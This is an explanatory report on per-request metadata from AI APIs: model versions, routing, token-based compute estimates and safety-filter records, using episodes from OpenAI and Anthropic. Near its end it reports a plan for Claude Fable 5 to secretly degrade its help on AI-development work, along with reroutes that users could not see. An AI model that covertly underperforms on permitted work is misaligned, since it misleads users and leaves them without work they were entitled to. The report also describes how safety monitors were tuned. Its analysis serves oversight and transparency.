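# Per-request disclosure metadata for deployed AI systems: what it records, whether it can be trusted, and whether it helps oversight

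## What is per-request disclosure metadata?

Per-request disclosure metadata is a machine-readable record of how an AI service handled one request. It can show which version of a model answered, how much computation the answer took, whether a safety filter acted, and where the resulting text or image came from. The record usually consists of labelled fields, such as the model name, the time and the amount of text processed.

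Such a record can add information because an AI service is more than a model. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international conference of scientists and officials, defines an AI model as a program that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system combines one or more models with other components, such as content filters and a user interface. Often one organisation, the provider, runs the model and returns its output, while another, the deployer, builds the system into a product or uses it in its own work. For example, a bank that offers its customers a chat assistant may be a deployer whose software sends each question to a provider through an API, an interface between programs. The customer sees the chat window but little of how the answer is produced.

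### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer asks this assistant whether the bank can reverse a transfer. The bank's software sends the question in a request that names a model. The name may identify a snapshot, which is one fixed version of the model, or it may be an alias, which the provider can switch to a different version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of what nine providers and seven hosting companies disclose, traced the alias deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A useful record therefore includes both the name the caller requested and the snapshot it referred to at that moment.

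The request may next reach a router, software that chooses which model or settings will handle it, mostly to avoid using an expensive model for an easy question. The metadata should record the router's choice. Amazon's Bedrock platform has a field for this, invokedModelId, according to *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (Chen, 2026). Without such a field, the caller may not know that a router exists. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), which describes an open-source router, lists it as an advantage that client software needs no information about the routing layer. That router can also reply with a stored earlier answer or an immediate safety response, in which case no model runs. A compulsory "model" field would therefore need a value for requests that no model handled.

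A safety classifier, a separate model that screens requests or outputs, may also read the question. Some systems run it before the router chooses a model, and others run it after. If the classifier flags a problem, the service can refuse the request or pass it to a different model, which is called a fallback. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* explains that a refused request produces an ordinary response with the stop reason "refusal" and a category for the policy area. Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide* says that if the developer has set up a fallback, the reply includes a marker at each switch between models. Metadata can record whether the classifier acted, on what grounds, and which model took over.

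When the model computes an answer, a record can include the model snapshot used, the effort setting (how long the model may reason before it replies), and the number of input and output tokens. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models process and that providers bill for.

While it works, the model may call tools, such as a web search, a file lookup, or a function in the bank's own software. In OpenAI's reference for developers, each call has its own entry. The entry for a web search has an identifier, a status and the search queries, and can list the pages used. The entry for a function call has the function's name and the arguments the model supplied. For the bank, these entries would show whether the assistant looked up the current rules on transfers or answered from its training alone.

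An output filter may check the text before it reaches the customer. If the filter cuts the answer short, the record can include the reason. OpenAI's format distinguishes an answer that a content filter stopped from one that reached its maximum length, which could look identical in the chat window. Finally, the system sends the reply with a creation time and a unique response ID.

### Four kinds of fact

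Most of what a service could record along this path concerns provenance, model version, compute or safety filtering. Some of these are much easier to record in a metadata field than others.

Provenance is the origin of an output and the history of changes to it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of safeguards for general-purpose AI, gives the example of an image whose metadata records when it was created and which model produced it. In later versions of the image, the metadata also describes each edit. Provenance mainly helps people who encounter the output later and had no part in the original request.

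Model version can be hard to interpret, although it looks like the simplest of the four because it is a single string. The sample response in OpenAI's documentation has "gpt-6.2-astra" in its model field, and a reader cannot tell from that string whether it is an alias or a snapshot. The missing date doesn't settle the question, because Anthropic's newer dateless names denote fixed snapshots, as Abraham and Bucknall point out. Even a snapshot name does not fully describe the system that produced a response. Providers can change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, or store them at lower precision to save money. They can also keep the weights the same and change the system's standing instructions, classifiers, retrieval sources or routing rules. A version field that covered only the weights would miss these system changes. Abraham and Bucknall observe that current governance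 frameworks focus mostly on the model, although many changes happen in the surrounding system.

The available fields measure compute only indirectly. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), a specification for the format of model responses, includes token usage and the service tier (the class of capacity, such as standard or priority) but allows the usage field to be empty. A thousand tokens from a large model take far more computation than a thousand from a small one, so a reader can estimate compute from a token count only if they also know which model ran and roughly how large it is.

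Of the four kinds of fact, safety-filter status is the hardest to interpret when it is missing. An empty field could mean that no filter ran, that a filter ran and found nothing, or that the provider is withholding the status. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) proposes a per-answer "route receipt" in which providers would mark every hidden field as redacted and give a reason. This rule seems sensible for the other three kinds of fact as well.

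### Where the record lives, and who can read it

The same fact can be attached to the content, returned to the caller in the response, or recorded in a log. Its location largely determines who can use it.

Facts attached to the content travel with it, as a content credential (signed provenance metadata in the file) or a watermark (a signal hidden in the content itself). In principle, anyone with the file and the right software can read them, including a journalist or a social media platform with no connection to the provider. But many people handle the file, and *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that fairly simple processing can remove, forge or degrade both kinds of mark.

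Facts in the response go to the caller, which in the example is the bank's software. The customer sees only what the bank chooses to display. Schmalbach suggests short labels for end users ("web search used"), identifiers and resolved model names for developers, aggregate figures for administrators, and the fullest version for auditors.

A log stays on the systems of the provider, the deployer or a company in between, and its readers are mostly insiders. Chen surveyed eleven routers, cloud platforms and gateways (software through which an organisation sends its model traffic). At least six could keep the time, the caller and the model for each request while discarding the text. In organisations that use the gateway OpenRouter, every member can see the model, cost and timing of every other member's use. Security teams may receive exported copies, finance departments see totals, and the companies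 that host gateways hold the metadata themselves. The bank's customer and outside investigators see none of it unless someone with access hands it over. The response ID is therefore valuable because it lets a person who has one reply ask for the matching log entry.

A log can reveal what users asked about even after the text is deleted, because a router chooses a model based on the content of each request. To test this, Chen ran RouteLLM, an open-source router that picks between a strong and a weak model, on real conversations. An attacker who saw only twenty routing choices per user could tell a user who often asked medical questions from one who never did about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. Chen labels the result exploratory, and it fell short of the 75 percent mark set in advance, but it still shows that the model name in a log can carry personal information.

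### How the record differs from a model card

Developers already publish model cards, which set out a trained model's intended uses, evaluation results and known limitations, and system cards, which do the same for a whole system. A per-request record covers a single answer rather than every answer the model gives, and it contains no assessment of how good or safe the model is.

The card and the record are each of limited use without the other. If the bank's assistant gave a wrong answer on Tuesday afternoon, the card cannot show which version was serving customers then. The record might, but a snapshot name means little to a reader who cannot look up how that snapshot performed in testing. Both documents need to use the same name for the same version, and often they don't. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while its API offers dated snapshots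 such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card does not specify which snapshot produced the results. Across nine providers, Abraham and Bucknall found none that let an outsider trace an API response to the evaluation of the exact version that produced it.

### Hashes and digital signatures

Two standard tools from cryptography help to connect a record to the thing it describes.

A hash is a short, fixed-length string computed from any file or text by a public method. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches a given hash. Two people can therefore check that they hold identical files by comparing hashes. The hosting company Replicate identifies each model deployment by a hash, so an evaluator can record the hash during testing and check for the same one later. But someone who uses a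 model through an API does not have its files and cannot compute the hash independently, so the comparison still depends on the host reporting honestly.

A digital signature shows who vouched for a text and that nobody has changed it since. The signer keeps one key secret and publishes a matching one. Software combines the secret key with the text's hash to make the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. If someone alters the text or signs with a different key, the check fails. A valid signature is not evidence that the text is true, because a provider can also sign a false model name.

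### From labels on content to identifiers for agents

Policy discussion of these records began with where content came from. In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published a report on AI accountability. One part of it, NTIA's *AI Output Disclosures* (2024), called it a high priority to make AI outputs easier to identify and trace. It distinguished provenance from three ways of establishing or communicating it: authentication with signed metadata, watermarking, and labels that a platform shows its users. The agency warned that authenticated content may be inaccurate, and that missing provenance data does not necessarily show anything about where content came from. The discussion covered which system had generated an output and whether other tools had altered it, but not computation or safety filters.

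A parallel line of work started from AI agents, systems that pursue goals with little supervision. Their actions, such as booking flights and moving money, need a different kind of mark from the label an image can carry. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses three measures. Agent identifiers would let a bank or website know that it was dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. Real-time monitoring would let deployers catch bad behaviour as it happened, without necessarily storing anything. Activity logs, held by deployers and by the companies whose tools agents use, would support later investigations. The paper acknowledges a privacy risk, because once agents do much of a person's business, information about the agent is close to information about the person. It recommends collecting more detail for riskier activities.

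Later that year, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) worked out the identifier in more detail. Each ID belongs to an instance, which is roughly one user's chat session with one system. The ID combines a unique string with attributes such as a system card, past incidents, or links to other instances that the first one created. In one scenario, an agent creates several sub-agents to make scam calls. The telephone company logs each caller's ID, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. *IDs for AI Systems* concedes that tracing internet addresses might lead the police to the same agent and user, only more slowly. An instance is also a larger unit than a request, since a single session can contain dozens of requests, and different models may answer them.

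The same paper describes three threats to trust in an ID: an attacker might alter it in transit, forge one in somebody else's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections deal with the first threat and signatures with the second, while the third requires a secure link between the ID and the particular output. The paper calls an ID verifiable if it withstands all three, but a verifiable ID can still be wrong. The paper gives the example of GPT-4. By April 2024 OpenAI had released several new versions without updating the system card, so an ID that linked to the card would have led readers to an out-of-date description.

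One response is to have a third party certify the claims, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes. The paper also proposes "identity binding", which ties an agent to a person or company that can answer for it. It cites a discouraging precedent for certification in TRUSTe, a firm that certified websites' privacy policies but often made no checks. One study found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were less trustworthy than those without it.

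Progress since then has been modest. Bengio and colleagues judged in late 2025 that identity schemes for agents were too new to assess, and *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, found no technical standard that covers a task delegated to an agent from start to finish. Prototypes exist, such as the public registry that *AICID* (2026) describes for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Its entries list the base model, its version and the human operator, but they describe a contributor and would not show which model answered a particular request. For the record of a single request, the practical question is still who could learn what from it and whether they could rely on it, as the bank's customer would ask after a wrong answer.

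## Which facts do providers already return, and what is missing?

If the bank investigated its wrong answer, it would start with whatever its software had saved from the provider's response. The main APIs return an identifier, a model name, token counts and a reason for stopping, and often a service tier and an entry for each tool call. Most of these fields seem to exist for debugging and billing, and most of the missing facts are ones that neither purpose requires.

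### What a response contains

API documentation marks some fields as required and others as optional. A required field always appears, but its value may be null, meaning empty, so only required fields that can't be null always provide information. In Anthropic's library for the Ruby programming language, the field for the region where the model ran is required but can be null, while the input and output token counts must be whole numbers.

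The bank would probably look at the model name first. OpenAI's *Get a model response*, a reference page for developers, describes this field as the ID of the model that generated the response. The field always appears, but its roughly ninety listed values include both aliases, such as "gpt-5.5", and dated snapshots, such as "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23". OpenAI often changes the model behind some aliases. Its *Changelog* (2026) records that the company introduced the alias "chat-latest" on 28 May and switched it to a newer model on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October.

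A system's behaviour can also change while its model name stays the same. On 25 September OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it had released three days earlier. It kept both model names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Responses from before and after the fix would therefore have the same model string, and customers could tell them apart only by comparing their creation times with the changelog.

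Google defines its ModelVersion field as the version used to generate the response. That is closer to what an investigator needs, but the field can be missing. Google's *FirebaseAILogic Framework Reference*, which documents a library for app developers, states that the library returns "unknown-model-version" when Google's servers send no version. Software that checks only whether the field is filled would count this string as a model version.

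Identifiers are better covered. OpenAI puts a response ID in the body of the reply and a separate request ID in its headers, the technical lines that accompany a web response. According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, callers can also attach their own identifier of up to 512 characters, which the company logs. If the connection fails before a reply arrives, the caller can give this identifier to OpenAI's support team, who can look up whether and when the company received the request. OpenAI's libraries do not add this identifier automatically, so the bank's software must add it to every request.

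Providers are less consistent about returning the time of the answer. OpenAI always returns a creation time, and Open Responses requires one. Google's cloud documentation lists the time of the request. None of the eleven top-level fields in the reply in Anthropic's *Create a Message* is a creation time, so the caller's software has to record the time itself. The time matters because it is often the only way to work out which version an alias referred to.

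The service tier is one of the few request settings for which a provider also returns the value it used. If the caller sets a tier, OpenAI's response contains the tier that served the request, which may differ from the one requested. If the caller sets none, the field can be absent, as it is in OpenAI's sample response. Anthropic's sample response includes the tier, the speed mode and the processing region.

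Both companies also record the use of their own tools, but OpenAI's usage summary counts only billable web searches, not discounted searches or actions such as opening a page. The entry for each search is a better guide to what the model consulted, although the caller has to request the full list of sources in advance. OpenAI can also omit the summary, or leave out of it any image-generation calls whose usage records are incomplete.

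Providers differ most in how they report filter results. Google's *GenerateContentResponse* reports safety ratings and a finish reason for each candidate answer, with separate feedback on the prompt. Google's cloud version sends the prompt feedback only when a violation leaves no answer to return. OpenAI returns error codes such as "cyber_policy" for some blocked requests, and Anthropic returns a refusal category.

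Many of the remaining fields repeat what the caller sent. Several of the 39 fields in OpenAI's response object contain the caller's instructions, list of tools and sampling settings. These fields help a developer reconstruct the request but do not show what happened on OpenAI's side.

### The April 2026 survey

In May 2026 Schmalbach published a comparison of eight platforms and serving stacks (software for running models on one's own machines), based on documentation read on 29 April. Schmalbach found parts of a per-request record on all eight, but none offered a record of the full route that could be passed along with an answer from one system to another.

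| Platform | Facts in the documentation | Facts the survey did not find |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Service tier used, web-search entries, citations | How an alias resolved; a general record of fallbacks |
| Anthropic | Assigned service tier, web-search entries, citations, usage counts | Resolved version; full path of a fallback |
| Amazon Bedrock | Service tier used; model chosen by the prompt router | Tool-search entries; region for each request |
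| Google | Stable and "latest" model names, thinking budget, routing settings | The route that served the request |
| Microsoft Foundry | Notices of model retirement; router modes | Any per-answer record of the route |
| OpenRouter | Routing and fallback settings; model that answered after a fallback | Tool-search entries; a single combined record |

The other two entries, the open-source stacks vLLM and SGLang, let the operator see settings, logs or performance metrics but don't produce a portable record by default.

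The surveyed providers tend to disclose facts that affect what they charge. OpenRouter can switch models when a model's host is down, is over its limit or refuses the request on moderation grounds. It charges for whichever model answers, and it returns that model's name. Amazon similarly reports the effective service tier in the response, in its event log and in its metrics.

Google warns customers that they cannot control which region processes a request sent through its global endpoint, and the survey found no field that reveals the region afterwards. Microsoft's router can favour quality, cost or a balance of the two when choosing a model. Microsoft warns that the effective limit on input length is that of the smallest underlying model, so a developer who sends a long contract through the router would want to know which model received it.

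Schmalbach included only platforms whose documentation showed at least one relevant field, so the survey was bound to find fragments on all of them. The more informative result is that none of these platforms had a combined record. The survey also missed some fragments. It omits Google's ModelVersion field, probably because the Google pages it used cover model names, generation settings and endpoints but not the response format. If a field is missing from the survey, that is therefore only modest evidence that the provider doesn't return it.

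### What has changed since April

Later releases have filled some gaps, mainly at OpenAI and Anthropic. Since 4 June, developers have been able to request moderation scores, a classifier's ratings of possible harm, in the same response as the answer. On 23 June, OpenAI added a dashboard that groups blocked requests by the end-user identifiers developers supply. On 8 September, it made generally available a tool for diagnosing prompt caching, which reuses stored work when many requests begin with the same text. If the reuse fails, the tool can show a reason, such as a change of model, reasoning effort or service tier since an earlier response.

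OpenAI's response format now also includes the reasoning mode (standard or pro) and the cybersecurity access programme that applied to the request. The access programme is useful for oversight because it shows whether the caller had special permission to use the model for tasks such as testing exploits.

Anthropic has narrowed the gap that the survey found in its fallback records. Responses from its server-side fallback, which is in beta, include the name of the model that answered and a list of each attempt.

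On 30 July OpenAI replaced its Priority service tier with Fast mode, and existing requests for "priority" began to use Fast mode automatically. The response still contains "priority" whichever name the caller uses. This makes old records harder to interpret, because the word refers to one product in a record from June and another in a record from August. A format meant for later investigation would need dated definitions of its values as well as stable field names.

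Since 21 October, OpenAI has also let organisations restrict in advance which service tiers their projects use. This resembles Schmalbach's suggestion that providers should let customers set constraints on the route and then show whether those constraints were met. The response can confirm which tier was used, but OpenAI has no equivalent record for the whole route.

### The route receipt

Schmalbach's proposed remedy is the route receipt. Version 0.1 has ten required fields.

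| Required field | Content |
|---|---|
| schema_version, receipt_id, request_id | Version of the format, and identifiers for the receipt and the request |
| served_at | Date and time |
| model_identifier_type | Fixed version, moving alias, router or unknown |
| fallback | None, occurred, unknown or redacted; can include a reason |
| safety | None, intervened, unknown or redacted; can include a category and the visible action |
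| region_class | User-selected region, data zone, global, provider default, unknown or redacted |
| completion_status | Complete, length limit, tool error, safety block, other error or unknown |
| redactions | List of hidden fields, each with a reason |

Optional fields cover the requested and resolved model, the service tier, the effort setting, tools, truncated input, the chain of companies that handled the request, and how long the record will be kept. Providers can add their own fields in a separate section.

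The format's main contribution is to record what the caller requested separately from what the service delivered. If a customer asks for priority capacity during a busy period and gets standard capacity, the receipt contains both values and the reason "capacity". It can also list the requested model name, such as "contract-pro-latest", beside the dated version that handled the request. Providers already return fields that cover much of this, so the proposal mostly involves collecting and standardising them.

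The format has separate values for "none", "unknown" and "redacted" so that empty fields aren't ambiguous. Each redaction has one of seven reasons: privacy, security, safety, trade secret, contract, not collected, or not applicable. "Not collected" is particularly useful because it would save an investigator from demanding data that never existed.

A redaction can also specify which of the four audiences (end users, developers, administrators and auditors) may see the hidden value. End users would not see the filter's thresholds or the router's scores. Developers would get only broad reasons for a fallback or a safety action, without details that might help someone evade a filter. Administrators could look for signs that someone was probing the system. Auditors would also receive the justification for each redaction and evidence of who had access.

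The schema has two weaknesses as an oversight tool. First, none of the ten required fields contains the model's name, so a provider could mark the identifier as "fixed", omit the optional field for the resolved model, and still produce a valid receipt. Second, the list of redactions is required but can be empty, and the schema does not require providers to list the optional fields they omit. In the text, Schmalbach asks providers to explain what they hide, but software that checked receipts against the schema would not detect a failure to do so. Requiring the resolved-model field, with "redacted" as a permitted value, would fix the most serious case.

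The schema has also aged quickly. Its effort field accepts settings from "minimal" to "xhigh". OpenAI introduced a "max" setting with GPT-5.6 in July, and Anthropic offers one too. A receipt for such a request would have to record the effort as "unknown" or leave it out. Schmalbach maintains the specification personally, and no standards body has adopted it, so it is not clear who would keep the values up to date. (OpenTelemetry, an established standard for software monitoring, already has fields for requested and responding models, but it is designed for operators.)

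Schmalbach anticipates several objections. Most people asking for a recipe do not want routing details, so Schmalbach would hide the full receipt until someone needs it. Providers have legitimate secrets, so the receipt excludes hidden reasoning, router logic and safety thresholds. Schmalbach accepts that a provider could produce plenty of metadata and still route requests badly, and argues only that users need a record before they can challenge a decision.

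Some customers have rules about how their requests are routed. A bank might have promised its regulator that customer data would stay in one region, and a correct answer from somewhere else would still break that promise. For regulated work, this is a persuasive reply to perhaps the most basic objection to disclosing the route, that it doesn't matter if the answer is good. For ordinary chat, the case for disclosure rests more on the occasional need to explain a bad answer.

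The proposal is a position paper whose evidence comes from documentation. Schmalbach did not measure how often aliases move or fallbacks occur, or test whether receipts help anyone find a fault. The paper suggests two experiments. One would send fixed prompts to moving aliases over time and log the resolved model. The other would deliberately trigger errors, where the terms of service allow, to see whether the resulting fallback is visible. Until someone runs these experiments, the receipt is best read as a careful list of what a record should contain.

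### Why token counts are a poor measure of compute

The receipt records the requested effort and whether the model finished, ran out of budget or received less than the caller asked for. It has no field for tokens, arithmetic or energy. The APIs do return token counts, but converting these into computation requires another number.

Engineers usually measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A common approximation for running a language model is:

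FLOPs ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. The active ones are those that the model uses for a given token, which in many large models are a small fraction of the total. Each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which explains the factor of 2. For a model with 100 billion active parameters and a request of 5,000 tokens:

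2 × 10¹¹ × 5,000 = 10¹⁵ FLOPs

A model with 10 billion active parameters would need about 10¹⁴ FLOPs for 5,000 tokens, and one with a trillion would need about 10¹⁶, a hundred times as much for the same number of tokens.

For a model with published weights, anyone can look up the parameter count and do this calculation, provided the host actually ran that model. Developers of the leading closed models generally keep parameter counts secret, so outsiders can't do the calculation even when they have the token count. They can't reliably infer the computation from the price either. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent on 30 July, three weeks after its release, and customers could not tell from the cut how much the computation had changed, if at all.

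This secrecy also helps explain why providers might resist a compute field. If a response contained both the exact FLOPs and the number of tokens, a reader could estimate the number of active parameters by dividing the FLOPs by twice the number of tokens. In the example above, 10¹⁵ divided by twice 5,000 gives 100 billion. A provider could instead disclose a band, such as "between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOPs", which would still distinguish an answer that used little compute from one that used a lot. The bands would have to be wide, because a customer with thousands of records could otherwise narrow down the number of active parameters.

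Even with a known parameter count, the approximation is rough. It leaves out the computation for comparing each token with earlier ones, which becomes significant for very long inputs. It also overstates the computation for cached input, because the provider reuses earlier results. If 4,000 of the 5,000 tokens came from a cache, the estimate would fall to about a fifth, or 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. OpenAI and Anthropic both report cached tokens separately, so readers can make this correction.

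The size of a token also varies between models, because they divide text differently. In one of Anthropic's sample responses, the same request counts as 535 input tokens for one model and 412 for another. Anthropic also warns that its token counts do not match the visible text one to one, because it converts each request into another format before the model reads it. Even an empty reply has some output tokens.

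Many current models write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer, and providers often withhold this text or show only a summary. OpenAI reports the number of these tokens as "reasoning_tokens" and Anthropic reports it as "thinking_tokens". These counts are useful because a two-line answer may follow thousands of tokens of reasoning, but callers cannot check them when the provider does not return the full reasoning text.

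The effort setting is a weaker clue. OpenAI accepts seven levels from "none" to "max", though not every model supports all of them, and Anthropic accepts five from "low" to "max". The levels are instructions to the model and do not correspond to fixed amounts of computation. Under Anthropic's adaptive setting, the model decides when and how much to reason, so two requests at "high" can use very different amounts of computation. Anthropic's response has no field for effort, so the caller has to record the setting when sending the request. OpenAI's response can include the effort setting, but its documentation describes only the returned reasoning mode and context, not the effort, as the values actually used.

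The main token count may omit some computation, such as that of a router or safety classifier that uses its own model. If a classifier stops one model and another takes over, Anthropic's headline figures cover only the model that produced the reply, and the reader has to add the earlier attempt from a separate list. OpenAI's response headers include the time taken to process a request, but a slow answer does not necessarily mean a large computation.

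Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's usage record includes energy use. It can't be calculated from FLOPs alone, because it also depends on the type of chip, how many requests the chip handles at once, and the data centre's cooling and other overheads. Speed settings probably matter too. OpenAI's Ultrafast tier runs up to fourteen times faster than standard processing, which may mean sharing the hardware among fewer requests. A company-wide average for a typical prompt would be a poor guide to the energy used by a particular request, because length, model and effort vary so much.

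Existing fields therefore cover compute worst of the four kinds of fact, relative to how precise the fields look. A token count is exact, and it is useful for checking a bill or comparing two requests to the same model at the same settings, but not for comparing providers.

### Health records: a sector writes its own fields

Some deployers need facts that a general-purpose API will never supply. HL7, which sets standards for exchanging medical data, has drafted a guide called *AI Transparency on FHIR* for marking AI's influence on health records. The guide builds on FHIR, a widely used format in which each observation, care plan or document is a separate "resource". The draft is at the ballot stage, when members comment and vote, and HL7 has not yet published an official version.

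The guide describes four levels of detail. The least detailed is a tag called AIAST, short for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". It can cover a whole resource or a single element, so a diagnostic report could tag only the one diagnosis that AI suggested. The tag shows that AI was involved, but not whether a clinician reviewed the result. The drafters are experimenting with further codes to show that.

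The next level identifies the model. A provenance record links the medical data to an entry for the AI system, which has fields for its manufacturer and version and can include a model card. FHIR treats software as a kind of device, so hospitals can record the AI system in the structure they already use for equipment. The third level adds the inputs, such as the prompt, the patient's data and any clinical guidelines the system consulted. The fullest level covers the process, including each person's role. In one example, an AI system interprets a laboratory result and writes a care plan, and a named person verifies both.

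HL7's fields and the API fields hardly overlap. The health record has fields for the reviewer, the clinical sources and the exact data element that AI affected, none of which the model's provider would normally know. HL7's general guidance has no fields for service tiers, token counts or fallbacks, and does not distinguish the requested model from the one that answered. A hospital that used an outside provider would probably copy the model version from the API response. If that response contained an alias, the alias would end up in the patient's record, where a clinician might read it years after the provider had retired the model it referred to.

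The draft also describes its fullest level of detail as very verbose and suggests that hospitals may not be able to justify it beyond a model's initial use. A hospital that then kept only the tag would know that AI had influenced a diagnosis, but would have to look elsewhere for the model and version.

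## Should a response say that a safety filter acted on it?

A provider always knows when its own filter has blocked or redirected a request, so it chooses whether to say so in the response. Three times between September 2025 and June 2026, OpenAI or Anthropic introduced safety measures that users could not see in the affected replies. The second and third times, the company moved to add notices within days of the first complaints.

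### ChatGPT, September 2025

In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that moved some ChatGPT messages to a different model. The company had first described the idea as a safeguard for people in acute distress. On 28 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described it more broadly, saying that when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT might switch to a model designed to handle them with extra care (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

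Users got no other notice. The Decoder reported that some had identified a hidden model called "gpt-5-chat-safety", and that one user's technical review found that harmless emotional messages and questions about the model's own persona often went there. So if a user asked ChatGPT which model was active, the system could route that question too, and the answer might describe the model handling the question instead of the one that had handled the earlier message. Paying subscribers could not turn the routing off, according to Nield in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, and one of them called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater".

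### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

The next episode involved programmers, who had better tools for finding out what had happened. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026, announced that the company would route some high-risk cybersecurity traffic from this coding model to a less capable one. A fast classifier picked out requests related to cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then judged how risky they were.

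OpenAI tuned this monitor to catch as much as possible and accepted that it would sometimes stop low-risk work. On a deliberately difficult test set full of borderline cases, only 37.1 percent of the user prompts and 24.1 percent of the model responses that the monitor flagged were harmful or high-risk. Because the test set was so difficult, these figures do not measure the false-alarm rate in everyday use, but they suggest that some ordinary developers would be rerouted by mistake.

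On 12 February a subscriber noticed that the model had become much slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" in the model field, according to *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News. The response had contained the right name all along, but the Codex program did not display it. OpenAI was already planning notices, according to company guidance that a user quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum.

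The code for a notice followed on 16 February, when *add(core): safety check downgrade warning* (Matin, 2026) changed the Codex program to compare the model the server reported with the one the user had requested. If they differed, the user would see a warning for that turn, with directions for verifying their identity to regain access. A second change the next day, *Feat* (2026), added a machine-readable notice for other software to display, containing the original model, the replacement and a reason. The only permitted reason at first was "highRiskCyberActivity", but the developers planned to add others later, such as capacity planning.

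### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but has extra safeguards. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead, and Anthropic would tell the user in its own apps.

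By contrast, Anthropic stated in the original card that its safeguards for work on frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure that trains large models, "will not be visible to the user", as Willison (2026) pointed out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Fable 5 would keep answering, but methods such as altered prompts, steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity as it runs) or parameter-efficient fine-tuning (training a small number of weights) would make it less effective. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. It said it was worried that Claude might speed up other developers whose systems posed similar risks but had weaker safeguards.

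The model field, which had exposed the switch in February, would not have shown that a safeguard had acted here. It would have correctly contained "claude-fable-5", because Fable 5 was still answering. A customer who received flawed training code could not have known whether a safeguard or an ordinary mistake had caused the flaw.

The critics disagreed about whether the problem was the restriction itself or the fact that it was hidden. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, accepted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters. Lambert objected to a model that becomes less capable without the user being told, which the essay calls "categorically misaligned AI". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, also thought the restriction was legitimate and the original covert approach a serious mistake. Jeremy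 Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the restriction itself. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Howard's argument that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. A notice would resolve Lambert's main objection but not Howard's.

Anthropic published the policy but did not mark the affected answers, so nobody outside the company could tell which organisations were in the estimated 0.1 percent. Anyone using Fable 5 to develop AI therefore had a reason to distrust a poor answer, even if the policy did not apply to them.

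On 10 June Anthropic told reporters that it would make the safeguards visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It published the revised card on 11 June. Flagged requests about frontier AI development would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as requests about cybersecurity and biology already did.

### What Anthropic's API now returns

Suppose the bank's customer pastes a suspicious email into the assistant and asks what the attached program does. A classifier might mistake this for a request for help with malware. If the bank has not set up a fallback, Anthropic returns the refusal with the HTTP status 200, the code for a successful request, so a monitoring system that counts only errors would miss it. The stop_details object gives a readable explanation of the refusal and, usually, one of five categories.

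| Category | What the request could involve | Charged if refused before any output |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Cyber harm, such as malware | No |
| bio | Biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Developing competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Getting the model to reproduce its internal reasoning | Yes |
| general_harms | Other areas of the usage policy | No |

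Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger every category except reasoning_extraction, for which it gives no such warning.

If the bank has opted into Anthropic's server-side fallback, the customer gets an answer and the record looks different. In Anthropic's example, the main model field contains "claude-opus-4-8". The content begins with a fallback block, which has three parts:

- "from" is the model that declined, under the name the caller sent, which may be an alias.
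- "to" is the model that took over, always under its resolved ID.
- "trigger" gives the reason, which is a refusal, and its category.

The list of attempts, usage.iterations, shows that Fable 5 read the request but produced no output, and that Opus 4.8 produced 264 output tokens. The stop reason for the whole response is "end_turn", as for an ordinary answer, and stop_details is null. Software that checked only for refusals would count this as a normal response from the requested model.

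This is a much better record than users had in any of the three episodes, but the category can be null in either a refusal or a fallback block. Anthropic describes null as a normal, permanent value for refusals that fit no named category. In that case, the bank would know that a filter had acted but not which policy area was involved.

Later answers from the fallback model can also have no fallback block. For about an hour after a switch, Anthropic remembers which model served the conversation and sends later turns straight to it, which avoids paying for an attempt that would probably fail again. No model has declined these later turns, so they have no block or category. Someone investigating the customer's fifth message would have to notice the "fallback_message" entry in the usage list, then find the earlier turn where the switch happened.

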